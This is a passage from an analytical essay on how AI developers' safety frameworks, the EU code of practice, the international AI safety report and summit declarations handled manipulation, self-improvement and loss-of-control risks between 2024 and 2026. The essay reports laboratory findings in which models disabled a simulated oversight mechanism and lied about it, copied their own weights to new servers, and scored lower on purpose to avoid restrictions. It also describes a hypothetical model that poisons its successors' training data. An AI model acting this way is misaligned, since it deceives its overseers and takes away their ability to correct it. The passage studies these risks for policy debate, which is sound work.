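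Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change in Fortune under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the need for a response from society did not excuse OpenAI from making its own. The commentator also asked OpenAI's model o3 to assess the argument. Its response called the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion a research category. A chatbot's verdict carries little weight, but the recommendation is sensible, because OpenAI had created research categories for abilities that did not meet its criteria but might still contribute to severe harm, and it did not explain why persuasion should not be one.

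Manipulation reappeared a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which lists harmful manipulation and loss of control beside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI (2026) said the document was meant to explain how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach. OpenAI noted that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework, for which the company set the definition itself, did not list persuasion.

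Nuclear weapons are a better test of whether OpenAI applies its criteria evenly. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research tier because the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers such as access to fissile material. No one risks ridicule by worrying about nuclear war, so respectability does not explain the demotion. The demotion would be expected if difficulty of measurement shapes official lists.

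OpenAI published the criteria and the new categories on the same day and has not released any drafts, so this evidence does not show whether its staff chose the criteria first or decided what to track and then wrote criteria to fit. Google DeepMind added manipulation five months later, which suggests, at least, that a developer looking at similar models could reach the opposite conclusion.

### From self-improvement to research automation

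A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The early sign of this is an AI agent that is better than any human research scientist. The later sign is an improvement of a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, at a pace that lasts for several months.

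Anthropic also allows two ways to reach its threshold. Models might become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress might double in speed, probably because of research automation. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times more efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the speed, the same year would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time.

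In the older scenario, each system makes the next one easier or quicker to build. OpenAI's later sign measures speed but doesn't require this feedback. If every generation took four weeks, OpenAI would reach the Critical threshold even if none arrived faster than the last.

The opposite error could be more serious. Suppose one generation takes 20 weeks and each generation shortens the next by a fifth. The ninth generation is the first to take less than four weeks, and work on it starts after about 83 weeks. An endless series of such generations would take 20 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 100 weeks, so the ninth and all later ones would fit into the remaining 17. In practice, chip shortages and the time needed for experiments would stop the acceleration well before the end. But a company that waited to see whether the faster pace lasted several months could use up most of those 17 weeks. The early sign is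 meant to prevent this, provided that OpenAI can recognise a superhuman research scientist when it has one.

In July 2026, Anthropic came closer to including feedback by revising the second route so that the threshold is met only if the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration. It decided not to count a case in which progress stayed constant or slowed but would have been dramatically slower without advanced AI tools, because the trend might continue unchanged. It added that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

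The July revision follows Good's idea. It also allows a company to depend heavily on AI for its research and stay below this part of the threshold. The first route would still apply if models could replace the entire research staff.

The European experts' 2018 draft had also raised the possibility that later systems would not keep the values built into the first. Measuring research speed would not detect this. Anthropic covers a version of it under misaligned AI systems, where it warns that AI used inside AI companies could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen. Treating this risk separately from faster research has some merit, since a model could pass on bad values without speeding anything up.

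The thresholds also have very different consequences. For a model at the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI's only specific requirement is stronger security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the same forum as the earlier commentary, complained about this. Better security makes the model harder to steal, but it doesn't slow research or check whether the model is sabotaging that research. At the Critical level, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. That would interrupt the self-improvement scenario, but OpenAI has yet to describe safeguards that would allow work to resume.

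### When the measurement stands in for the risk

Both the forum post and the commentary raised the concern that a developer might satisfy its thresholds without dealing with the danger behind them. Anthropic's experience supports part of this criticism. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

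Anthropic responded by no longer relying on that judgement alone. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it thought the model had crossed the threshold. This is a good way to handle an unreliable measurement, because the precaution no longer depends on the measurement being exactly right. Version 3.4 omits the entry-level threshold, but its section on misaligned systems calls for a similar analysis.

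The later policy relies more on argument and less on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong case for safety that others can examine. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good case. OpenAI similarly treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and leaves the final decision to the judgement of an internal advisory group and company leaders. Both companies therefore treat test results as only part of the evidence, which makes it harder for an outsider to say that a company has broken its own rules.

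By November, Anthropic was also telling investors about the measurement problem. In a filing for its planned share sale, it warned that it might soon cross its threshold for acceleration, although none of its current models had done so. *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, an article on the Romanian news site Ziare.com, reports that the company admitted it had failed to identify significant accelerations before they happened and might fail again.

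OpenAI has since proposed another measure, "perplexity", which scores how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based partly on this score. Perplexity is easy to calculate but only remotely connected to any particular harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would combine the score with other evaluations. The main test for passing the first limit would be a developer's ability to monitor its models, which addresses loss of control much more directly than perplexity does.

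### Why self-improvement stayed on the lists

The developers have openly discussed self-improvement. OpenAI put the phrase "recursively self improving" in its framework, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a company post from September 2026 saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk still mentions existential threats. If pressure to seem respectable generally kept strange scenarios off official lists, self-improvement should have been one of the first that the companies dropped.

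AI developers may have been under less of that pressure than NIST, because many of their own staff and founders take the scenario seriously. They also have a commercial reason to mention it, since warning that a product may soon build its own successors makes the product seem more capable. This motive is weaker in a document for investors, who can sue over undisclosed risks and may not want to hear that a company could lose control of its research.

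Whether developers could measure a risk explains more of the pattern. They kept self-improvement in the form they could test, and OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons when it could not study them properly. Replication is the main exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic both demoted it even though tests existed. Their reasons concerned how much harm would follow, and neither company cited a lack of tests or called the idea far-fetched.

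Commercial interest shows more clearly in what the companies promise to do about a listed risk. OpenAI's 2025 version lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic went further in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk.

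Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This may well be right, but a company that did not want to stop would also make this argument. Either way, a developer gives up less by naming self-improvement as a risk when the promise attached to it depends on what competitors do.

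## 2024–2025: the drafts of the European code of practice for general-purpose AI

A developer that writes its own safety framework can remove a risk from it, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025. Companies have less choice under the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which a code of practice was meant to identify in more detail.

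Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code, with comments from hundreds of participants. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and lack of financial interests. They produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. Over those months they stopped listing automated AI research as a separate risk and removed large-scale discrimination from the main list, but they moved self-replication into the description of a risk that every signatory has to assess.

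Companies can choose whether to sign the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the code complies with the Act. Under the code itself, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Even so, including a risk on this list creates far more work for companies than including it in the European ethics guidelines of 2019 would have.

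### What the law counts as a systemic risk

The drafters had to work within Article 3(65) of the Act, which they reprinted in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It sets three conditions:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
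3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that trains a model to the businesses that build on it.

A model needs advanced abilities to copy itself or to do AI research unaided, and the feared result is a threat to public safety. The self-improvement and escape scenarios can therefore meet the definition without a very broad interpretation.

Suffering in AI systems fits poorly with the risks the Act covers. Even if a laboratory proved that its model suffers, the model would not be part of the public whose health and safety the Act protects, and it would have no fundamental rights under EU law. The phrase "society as a whole" could cover such suffering only if AI systems count as members of society or if their suffering affects people. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. If harm to an AI system doesn't count as harm, its severity is zero, and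 the risk is zero whatever the probability. The code's omission of AI suffering is therefore no evidence that the drafters thought it unlikely. The legislators may have had reasons for protecting only people, but those reasons cannot be found in the drafts of the code.

The drafters did include "non-human welfare" in the secondary lists of the December and March drafts. They probably meant animals, although the words don't exclude AI systems.

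Recital 110 of the Act supported including the stranger-sounding scenarios. A recital guides how a law is read but creates no duties of its own. This one gives examples of systemic risk, including models that copy themselves or train other models, in wording that the legislators borrowed closely from the G7 code. The first draft of the code of practice therefore added less than the law firm Freshfields suggested. In *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), Freshfields thought that the draft's risk types went beyond the Act and seemed inspired by the G7.

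Self-replication had thus gone from a voluntary American commitment in July 2023 to a European law a year later, although the 2023 tests had found models poor at it. Officials who copy from earlier lists are more likely to include scenarios already on them, and suffering in AI systems was on none of the lists they copied.

### Where each item went

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. Two law firms' summaries, Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action* and DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, list the same six types of systemic risk from the draft. The table's "main list" contains the risks that the drafters singled out as systemic in each version.

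| Item | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list, under its old name | Main list |
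| Automated AI research | Main list, as a separate item | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Self-replication | Not one of the six types | A capability to consider | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list | Optional list | Covered by fundamental rights, which companies must consider |

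The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released in December 2024, kept automated AI research under one of its main risks, loss of human oversight, as something that could "greatly accelerate" AI development, with unpredictable results. It also added automated AI research to a separate list of sources of risk, explaining that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves". A company still had to consider this capability when assessing whether people could control its models.

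The drafters had a point, since a model can be good at AI research without having harmed anyone. The same is true of hacking, yet they kept cyber offence on the main list by defining it as the attacks that hacking skills make possible. They could also have defined a research risk by its outcome, such as AI progress too fast for anyone to manage.

In March the drafters removed the reference to acceleration. They were now concerned that autonomous research might lead to the "unpredictable emergence" of risky models without adequate safeguards. A developer could reasonably include speed under that heading, but the description no longer mentions it, although speed was the part of the scenario that mattered most to Good. The drafters also added self-replication and self-improvement to the description of loss of control, while keeping both on the list of sources. In the final code, that description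 also covers models that autonomously create or improve other AI models.

One example in the March draft resembles the 2018 worry that later generations of AI might not keep the values built into the first. To illustrate an unacceptable level of risk, the drafters described a model that sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data and hiding weaknesses in the code that runs them. They added that they did not endorse the example's content.

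The law limited the coverage of self-improvement in a different way. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, but a developer might keep its best research model in-house. Under the March draft, companies did not have to notify the AI Office of models they didn't intend to place on the market. A company that used such a model heavily inside the business, or only to develop another advanced model for sale, had merely to "consider" notifying. A model that builds its own successor could therefore have gone unreported. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) does ask companies, when writing their safety frameworks, to take into account models they are developing or using.

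Of all the changes in these drafts, the renaming of "loss of control" to "loss of human oversight" looks most like the result of pressure to seem respectable. The new name sounds more like an administrative problem, and the drafters didn't explain it in their summary of the December changes. Three months later they restored the original name because commenters had found it clearer. If the drafters were worried about how "loss of control" sounded, they weren't worried enough to reject a request for clarity.

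### How the drafters chose

In December the drafters published the considerations behind their list of risks. Some came from the legal definition. Others concerned the harm itself, such as whether it would arrive quickly, cascade through society, be hard to reverse or need only a few people to cause it. Three practical considerations were whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least part of it could be assessed.

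NIST had included only risks that already had empirical evidence behind them. The European drafters instead invoked the precautionary principle, especially for risks where scientific data is too poor for a complete assessment, and told companies to extrapolate from current trends. Samwald and colleagues kept this principle in the final code. Under this principle, the fact that no one has observed runaway self-improvement is not a reason to leave the scenario out.

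The consideration about international recognition would count against a neglected risk even if the evidence for it were good. The drafters named the G7 code, the interim international scientific report on AI safety, a United Nations advisory body's report and a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Agreement among these may mean that many experts have examined a risk, or that each committee copied the last, as happened with self-replication. The drafters removed the practical considerations in March, saying that these might change and depended on each company's situation.

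### Too speculative, or too much work

The AI Office received 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. Its feedback form for the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked which risks the drafters should add to the main list, allowed 500 characters for the answer, and promised confidentiality. Most submissions are private, so scientists' influence is easiest to see in the choice of chairs. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, led the group on technical safeguards.

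Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model" in its published comments, *EU AI Act* (2024). It also wrote that automated research was not a risk in itself, but at best a factor that might increase other risks. A week later, the drafters made almost the same point about capabilities. Hugging Face may have persuaded them, though many other respondents could have made the argument too.

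The first objection is about evidence, and the drafters rejected it by keeping loss of control in every draft. The second is about classification, and it can be correct even if automated research is very dangerous.

Hugging Face also objected to the burden. It argued that large developers have the resources to investigate remote hazards on their own, while small ones depend on shared methods, which are hard to develop without agreed evidence. This connects its complaint about burden to its complaint about evidence, and a company that hosts open models has a commercial reason to make both. Hugging Face was sceptical of weapons risks as well as those that sound like science fiction. It called both remote and thought hacking and discrimination were better grounded, which is a more even standard than NIST's. Commenting on the third draft, it again called cyber offence the most concrete of the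 four remaining risks and complained that the list would exclude smaller developers.

The chairs ran separate workshops for the big developers. The European Commission (2025) said the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry in the final round. The workshops gave companies an opportunity to lobby, but that doesn't show what they asked for. After the final code came out, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta would not sign because of legal uncertainties and measures that went far beyond the Act. He objected to the code's scope and burden, and did not single out loss of control as far-fetched. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers loss of control.

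### Discrimination as a control case

The March 2025 draft removed discrimination from the main list of risks, even though automated systems have a long record of it and the harm is easy to explain to a minister. The removal therefore shows that a risk can be demoted for reasons other than sounding like science fiction.

The drafters gave two reasons. They wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt better with some of the serious risks they had removed. The first reason follows from Article 3(65). Discrimination, for example, doesn't depend on having one of the world's most advanced models, because a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate against thousands of people.

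The second reason for removing discrimination, that other parts of the AI Act already cover it, is weaker because the drafters did not apply it consistently. It should also have counted against harmful manipulation, which they kept on the main list while defining it partly through the Commission's guidelines on practices that the Act already prohibits.

The digital rights group CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that recital 110 explicitly mentions harmful bias and discrimination. This objection is good, since the same recital supports including self-replication, but it isn't decisive. A recital cannot override the definition in Article 3(65), and a risk the recital lists as an example can still fail the test of being specific to the most capable models.

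Under the March draft, companies had to define levels of risk for everything on the main list but not for the optional risks. They had to assess the risk of discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee that it would be systemic and specific to their model's high-impact capabilities. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that providers could then argue that they didn't need to share information about optional risks with the businesses using their models. The letter cites a 25 March report by the news service MLex that EU legislators had expressed "great concern" about the code.

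The legal mandate best explains these changes. It explains why discrimination was demoted, and it would exclude harm to AI systems however strong the evidence became. Automated research was mainly reclassified, with some loss of detail about speed. Selecting risks by the strength of the evidence would have produced nearly the opposite list, keeping discrimination and removing loss of control.

Commercial interest remains a possible explanation for the choice of risks. Hugging Face had complained in 2024 that the list followed the priorities of a few large developers, and removing discrimination from the list brought it closer to those developers' frameworks. The treatment of manipulation fits this explanation less well, because the final code still required companies to assess manipulation even though OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion a month after the third draft.

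The drafters partly reversed the demotion in July. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, the final code requires companies to list possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination can therefore return to a company's assessment, but only if the company decides that the risk is systemic, whereas it must treat loss of control as systemic.

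## 2024–2026: the international scientific report compared with the summit declarations

Governments commissioned the international scientific report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and its interim version was one of the documents that the drafters of the European code used to check whether a risk had international recognition. Bletchley was also the first in a series of summits. The next three, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, each produced a declaration. The report and the declarations therefore come from the same process and many of the same governments. Over those two years, the report came to include more evidence that AI systems might undermine human control, while the declarations stopped mentioning that possibility.

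### Who writes the report

Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. The interim report came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in late 2025. The number of contributing experts grew from 75 for the interim report to more than 100 for the 2026 report.

Governments take part through an advisory panel. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members for the interim report. According to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the panel helped shape the scope at the start and later commented on the full draft. By the 2026 edition, its members "provided technical feedback only" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The independent writers have had full discretion over the content of all three reports. They consider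 the panel's comments and use those they find appropriate.

This is almost the reverse of the European expert group's position in 2019. Governments don't have to endorse the report, which carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent their views. A nominee who finds a passage far-fetched can object, but the report doesn't need the nominee's signature.

The United States had a nominee on the panel for both the interim report and Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, but is missing from the 2026 list, which otherwise names the same countries. British officials still provide much of the secretariat, so the report is not fully independent of governments in practice.

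Bengio is one of the best-known scientists worried about losing control of AI, which may have affected how much space the reports gave the subject. But Arvind Narayanan, a critic of inflated claims about AI, has been a senior adviser on all three, and the 2026 report cites researchers who consider loss of control implausible.

### A scope built around uncertainty

The interim and 2025 reports each had sections on 13 risks. After a consultation, the 2026 report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, among others, which left eight risks, including loss of control.

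Bengio and colleagues explained that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The team concentrated on the areas where scientific understanding is thinnest, because the dilemma is worst there. Although both bodies claim to follow the evidence, Bengio's team took thin evidence as a reason to study a risk, whereas NIST had taken it in 2024 as a reason to omit one.

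The 2026 report accepts modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis as evidence for some risks, while noting that others have robust empirical support. It can therefore include a scenario that nobody has observed, provided it states how weak the support is. The interim report had already done this with an economic scenario. It described how wages might collapse if AI could do nearly all knowledge work, and added that economists considered such extreme outcomes "relatively fringe". The writers would probably have left this scenario out if they had been worried about their reputation.

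### The three scenarios from edition to edition

In May 2024, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI listed society losing control of general-purpose AI among the risks that could emerge, and noted that researchers debated how likely it was. The section on it grew from about three pages to ten in 2025, and was eight in 2026, when the whole report was much shorter. Page counts are a crude measure, but they show that the report wasn't phasing the subject out.

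According to the 2026 section, a system could cause loss of control only if it was able to undermine human control, it tended to use that ability harmfully, and people deployed it where it could do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or an energy grid.

On ability, the writers had new experiments to report:

- Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.
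- In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.
- Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.
- Leading models had begun to recognise fairly reliably that they were being tested, so good behaviour in a test had become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

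British officials had no evidence this direct in 2023, but the new findings have clear limits. Researchers set up the situations, sometimes with instructions that encouraged misbehavior, and the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, and that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether current abilities and tendencies would grow into one. They used evidence published before December 2025, so their assessment predates the incidents of the following summer.

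The Government Office for Science had used similar words in 2023, but its phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out" put the burden of proof on people who doubted an existential threat. The 2026 wording puts it on neither side, even though more evidence was available by then.

They also traced the concern to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, calling them foundational figures in computing. Here the scenario's age and origins give it some authority, though they can also make it look like science fiction.

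The report's treatment of AI research automation changed more gradually. Writing of the 2025 report ended on 5 December 2024, shortly before OpenAI published strong early results for its model o3. Bengio added a note saying that the results underscored the need to understand how developers' growing use of AI might affect the speed of AI development. The 2026 report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress, and gives AI that speeds up AI research as one possible cause of dramatic acceleration.

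The 2026 report's section on loss of control also notes progress in abilities related to automating AI research, which it says "can accelerate loss of control scenarios". The British discussion paper of 2023 never made this connection. But research automation still isn't one of the eight risks, and it is discussed mainly in the chapter on capabilities. As in 2023, the self-improvement scenario appears mainly as a question about the pace of progress.

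None of the three reports has a heading for suffering in AI systems. The 2026 section on loss of control mentions the possibility of machine minds only in a footnote, which says that its definitions of terms like "deception" assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious or sentient. The section also says that some people, as they grow attached to AI systems, may want to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons, but it treats this concern only as something that might lead somebody to release a system.

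The interim report recorded dissent on a separate final page headed "Differing views", whereas the later reports instead describe disagreements within each section. The 2026 report attributes the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

### What ministers signed

The Seoul summit produced a short declaration by national leaders, an annex on scientific cooperation and a longer statement by ministers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced all three in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris and New Delhi summits each produced one main text.

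| Text | Signatories | Uses of "severe" | AI evading human control | Chemical or biological weapons | Mentions the scientific report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 0 | No | No | In the annex |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | 0 | No | No | No |
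| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | No | No | No |

None of the four contains the phrase "loss of control", but the Seoul ministers described much of the escape scenario in other words. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or propensity to "evade human oversight", including by deception or by copying and adapting itself without permission. This wording is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's "issues of control". The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, named severe risks in the headline of its announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) opened with AI's ability to "dodge human control".

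The ministers also intended to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

The Paris text doesn't mention thresholds. The EU circulated a version three days before the summit, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). This version commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. It uses the word "risks" only once, for AI's risks to "information integrity". Most of it concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and international governance.

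All the EU's delegations had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The last hours of negotiation therefore do not explain the omission.

Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the statement, and that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder national security questions.

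A year later, the New Delhi declaration went further and used neither "risk" nor "safety" (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). The nearest passage, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", refers to "potential security aspects" that need more study. The word "voluntary", by contrast, appears ten times. A revised draft dated 10 February (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026) is almost identical to the final text, so nobody cut a passage on risk in the final days, though somebody may have cut one earlier.

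The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi text, along with China and Russia. This casts some doubt on Britain's explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. If weak treatment of national security had been its decisive objection, Britain should have refused in New Delhi as well.

### The institutes change their names

The UK and US governments both created AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025. The 2025 report lists the British body in its secretariat as the AI Safety Institute, and the 2026 report lists it as the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change three days after the Paris summit ended. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

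In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center was to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The subjects Kyle excluded were among the most ordinary on any list, so Britain's change was mostly not a retreat from scenarios that sound like science fiction. The renamed British institute was still measuring part of the boxing scenario. Bengio and colleagues reproduce its 2025 results on whether models could complete the steps needed to replicate themselves. The models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at other tasks.

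The American reason is closer to NIST's 2024 evidence rule. The word "demonstrable" could exclude loss of control for lack of evidence, but the center's list of demonstrable risks includes biological and chemical ones, for which NIST's own review had found little support. Lutnick's stated complaint, however, was about regulation, and he did not single out runaway AI as far-fetched.

### Why the declarations said less

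The summit declarations became less explicit about loss of control as the evidence for it grew, which suggests that evidence did not determine their wording. In May 2024, when the interim report called loss of control a debated possibility, ministers described the danger in detail. In February 2026 they did not mention it, although that year's report included several laboratory demonstrations of models undermining oversight. The 2026 report's finding of no immediate danger doesn't explain the change, because no one had found an immediate danger in 2024 either.

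A declaration and a 200-page scientific report are very different documents, so it is fairer to compare the declarations with each other. Their uses of "severe" fell from eight to none, a decline too large for differences in length to explain.

Embarrassment about strange scenarios such as escaping AI does not explain the omissions well either, because more familiar dangers disappeared at the same time. The Seoul ministers had named chemical and biological weapons. By 2026 several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, and criminals were using AI in cyberattacks. The Paris and New Delhi texts mention neither these weapons nor cyberattacks, though drafters afraid only of sounding like science fiction would have had no reason to leave them out.

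Ministers from the host countries were also willing to have their names at the front of the scientific report, which discusses human extinction. Clara Chappaz, the French minister responsible for AI, and Kyle signed a foreword to the 2025 report saying there would be no adoption of AI without safety. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government that hosted the New Delhi summit, wrote in the 2026 report that safety and security "remain critical priorities". He also praised thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which his government's declaration does not mention.

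Still, neither the French nor the Indian minister's foreword mentions loss of control. Lee Jong-Ho, the South Korean science minister, had referred in the interim report to "autonomous systems exceeding human control", and his government co-hosted the summit with the most explicit text. The French and Indian ministers may have been comfortable with safety in general but less comfortable with this scenario, though three short forewords are too little evidence to tell.

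The hosts' priorities explain more. France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, and the priorities in its statement included accessibility, labour markets and sustainability. India organised its own summit around seven pillars, including human capital, energy efficiency and the use of AI for economic growth. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts this with the emphasis on frontier risks at earlier summits and says that India "widened the lens" to give development more prominence. A government whose people have limited access to advanced AI can reasonably choose this focus without taking a view on whether AI could escape control. In his foreword, Vaishnaw tied AI safety for India and the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

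Competition pushed in the same direction. The title of Nolan (2026), *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration and a $200 billion boost*, pairs the declaration with money, and a country hoping to attract investment has little reason to open the proceedings with a warning. The American position is clearer still, because Vance and Lutnick both presented safety rules as an obstacle to innovation. This could be called respectability pressure, since "safety" had become an awkward word to use in front of the US government. But the government objected that safety talk leads to regulation, which is different from thinking the risks absurd.

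The need for signatures is the hardest explanation to assess. The declaration with the most signatories says the least about risk, as one would expect if every additional government can object to something. The New Delhi declaration repeatedly uses the word "voluntary" and promises to respect national sovereignty, which suggests that the drafters were trying to reassure governments that feared new obligations.

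The Seoul summit is a counterexample, because the larger group agreed on the more explicit text. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration that doesn't mention severe risks. The next day, ministers from those ten countries and 17 others signed the statement that mentions them repeatedly. The ministers' text was probably more explicit because it was longer and their job was more technical.

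MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements. That may have made agreement easier. But Chinese officials probably would not have found the escape scenario too strange to endorse, because four months later a Chinese standards committee published its own warning about AI seizing control from humans.

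## Suffering scenarios and official risk lists, 2016–2026

The summit declarations stopped mentioning loss of control, but the scientific report, the European code and the developers' frameworks all kept it. None of these documents mentions suffering in AI systems. The European expert group raised it in a footnote to its 2018 draft but removed it four months later. Separating three claims that people often merge helps to measure how complete the omission is.

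### Three claims about AI and suffering

One claim is that AI systems may themselves suffer. To suffer, a system would have to be conscious and able to feel bad, but it would not have to be powerful or out of control. A laboratory could make it suffer while following all of the laboratory's own safety rules.

A much larger claim is that AI may lead to an s-risk, meaning suffering on an astronomical scale. The victims could be artificial minds, as in Sotala and Gloor's suffering subroutines, or people or animals. For example, AI could allow a cruel government to stay in power permanently, causing vast suffering even if no machines were conscious.

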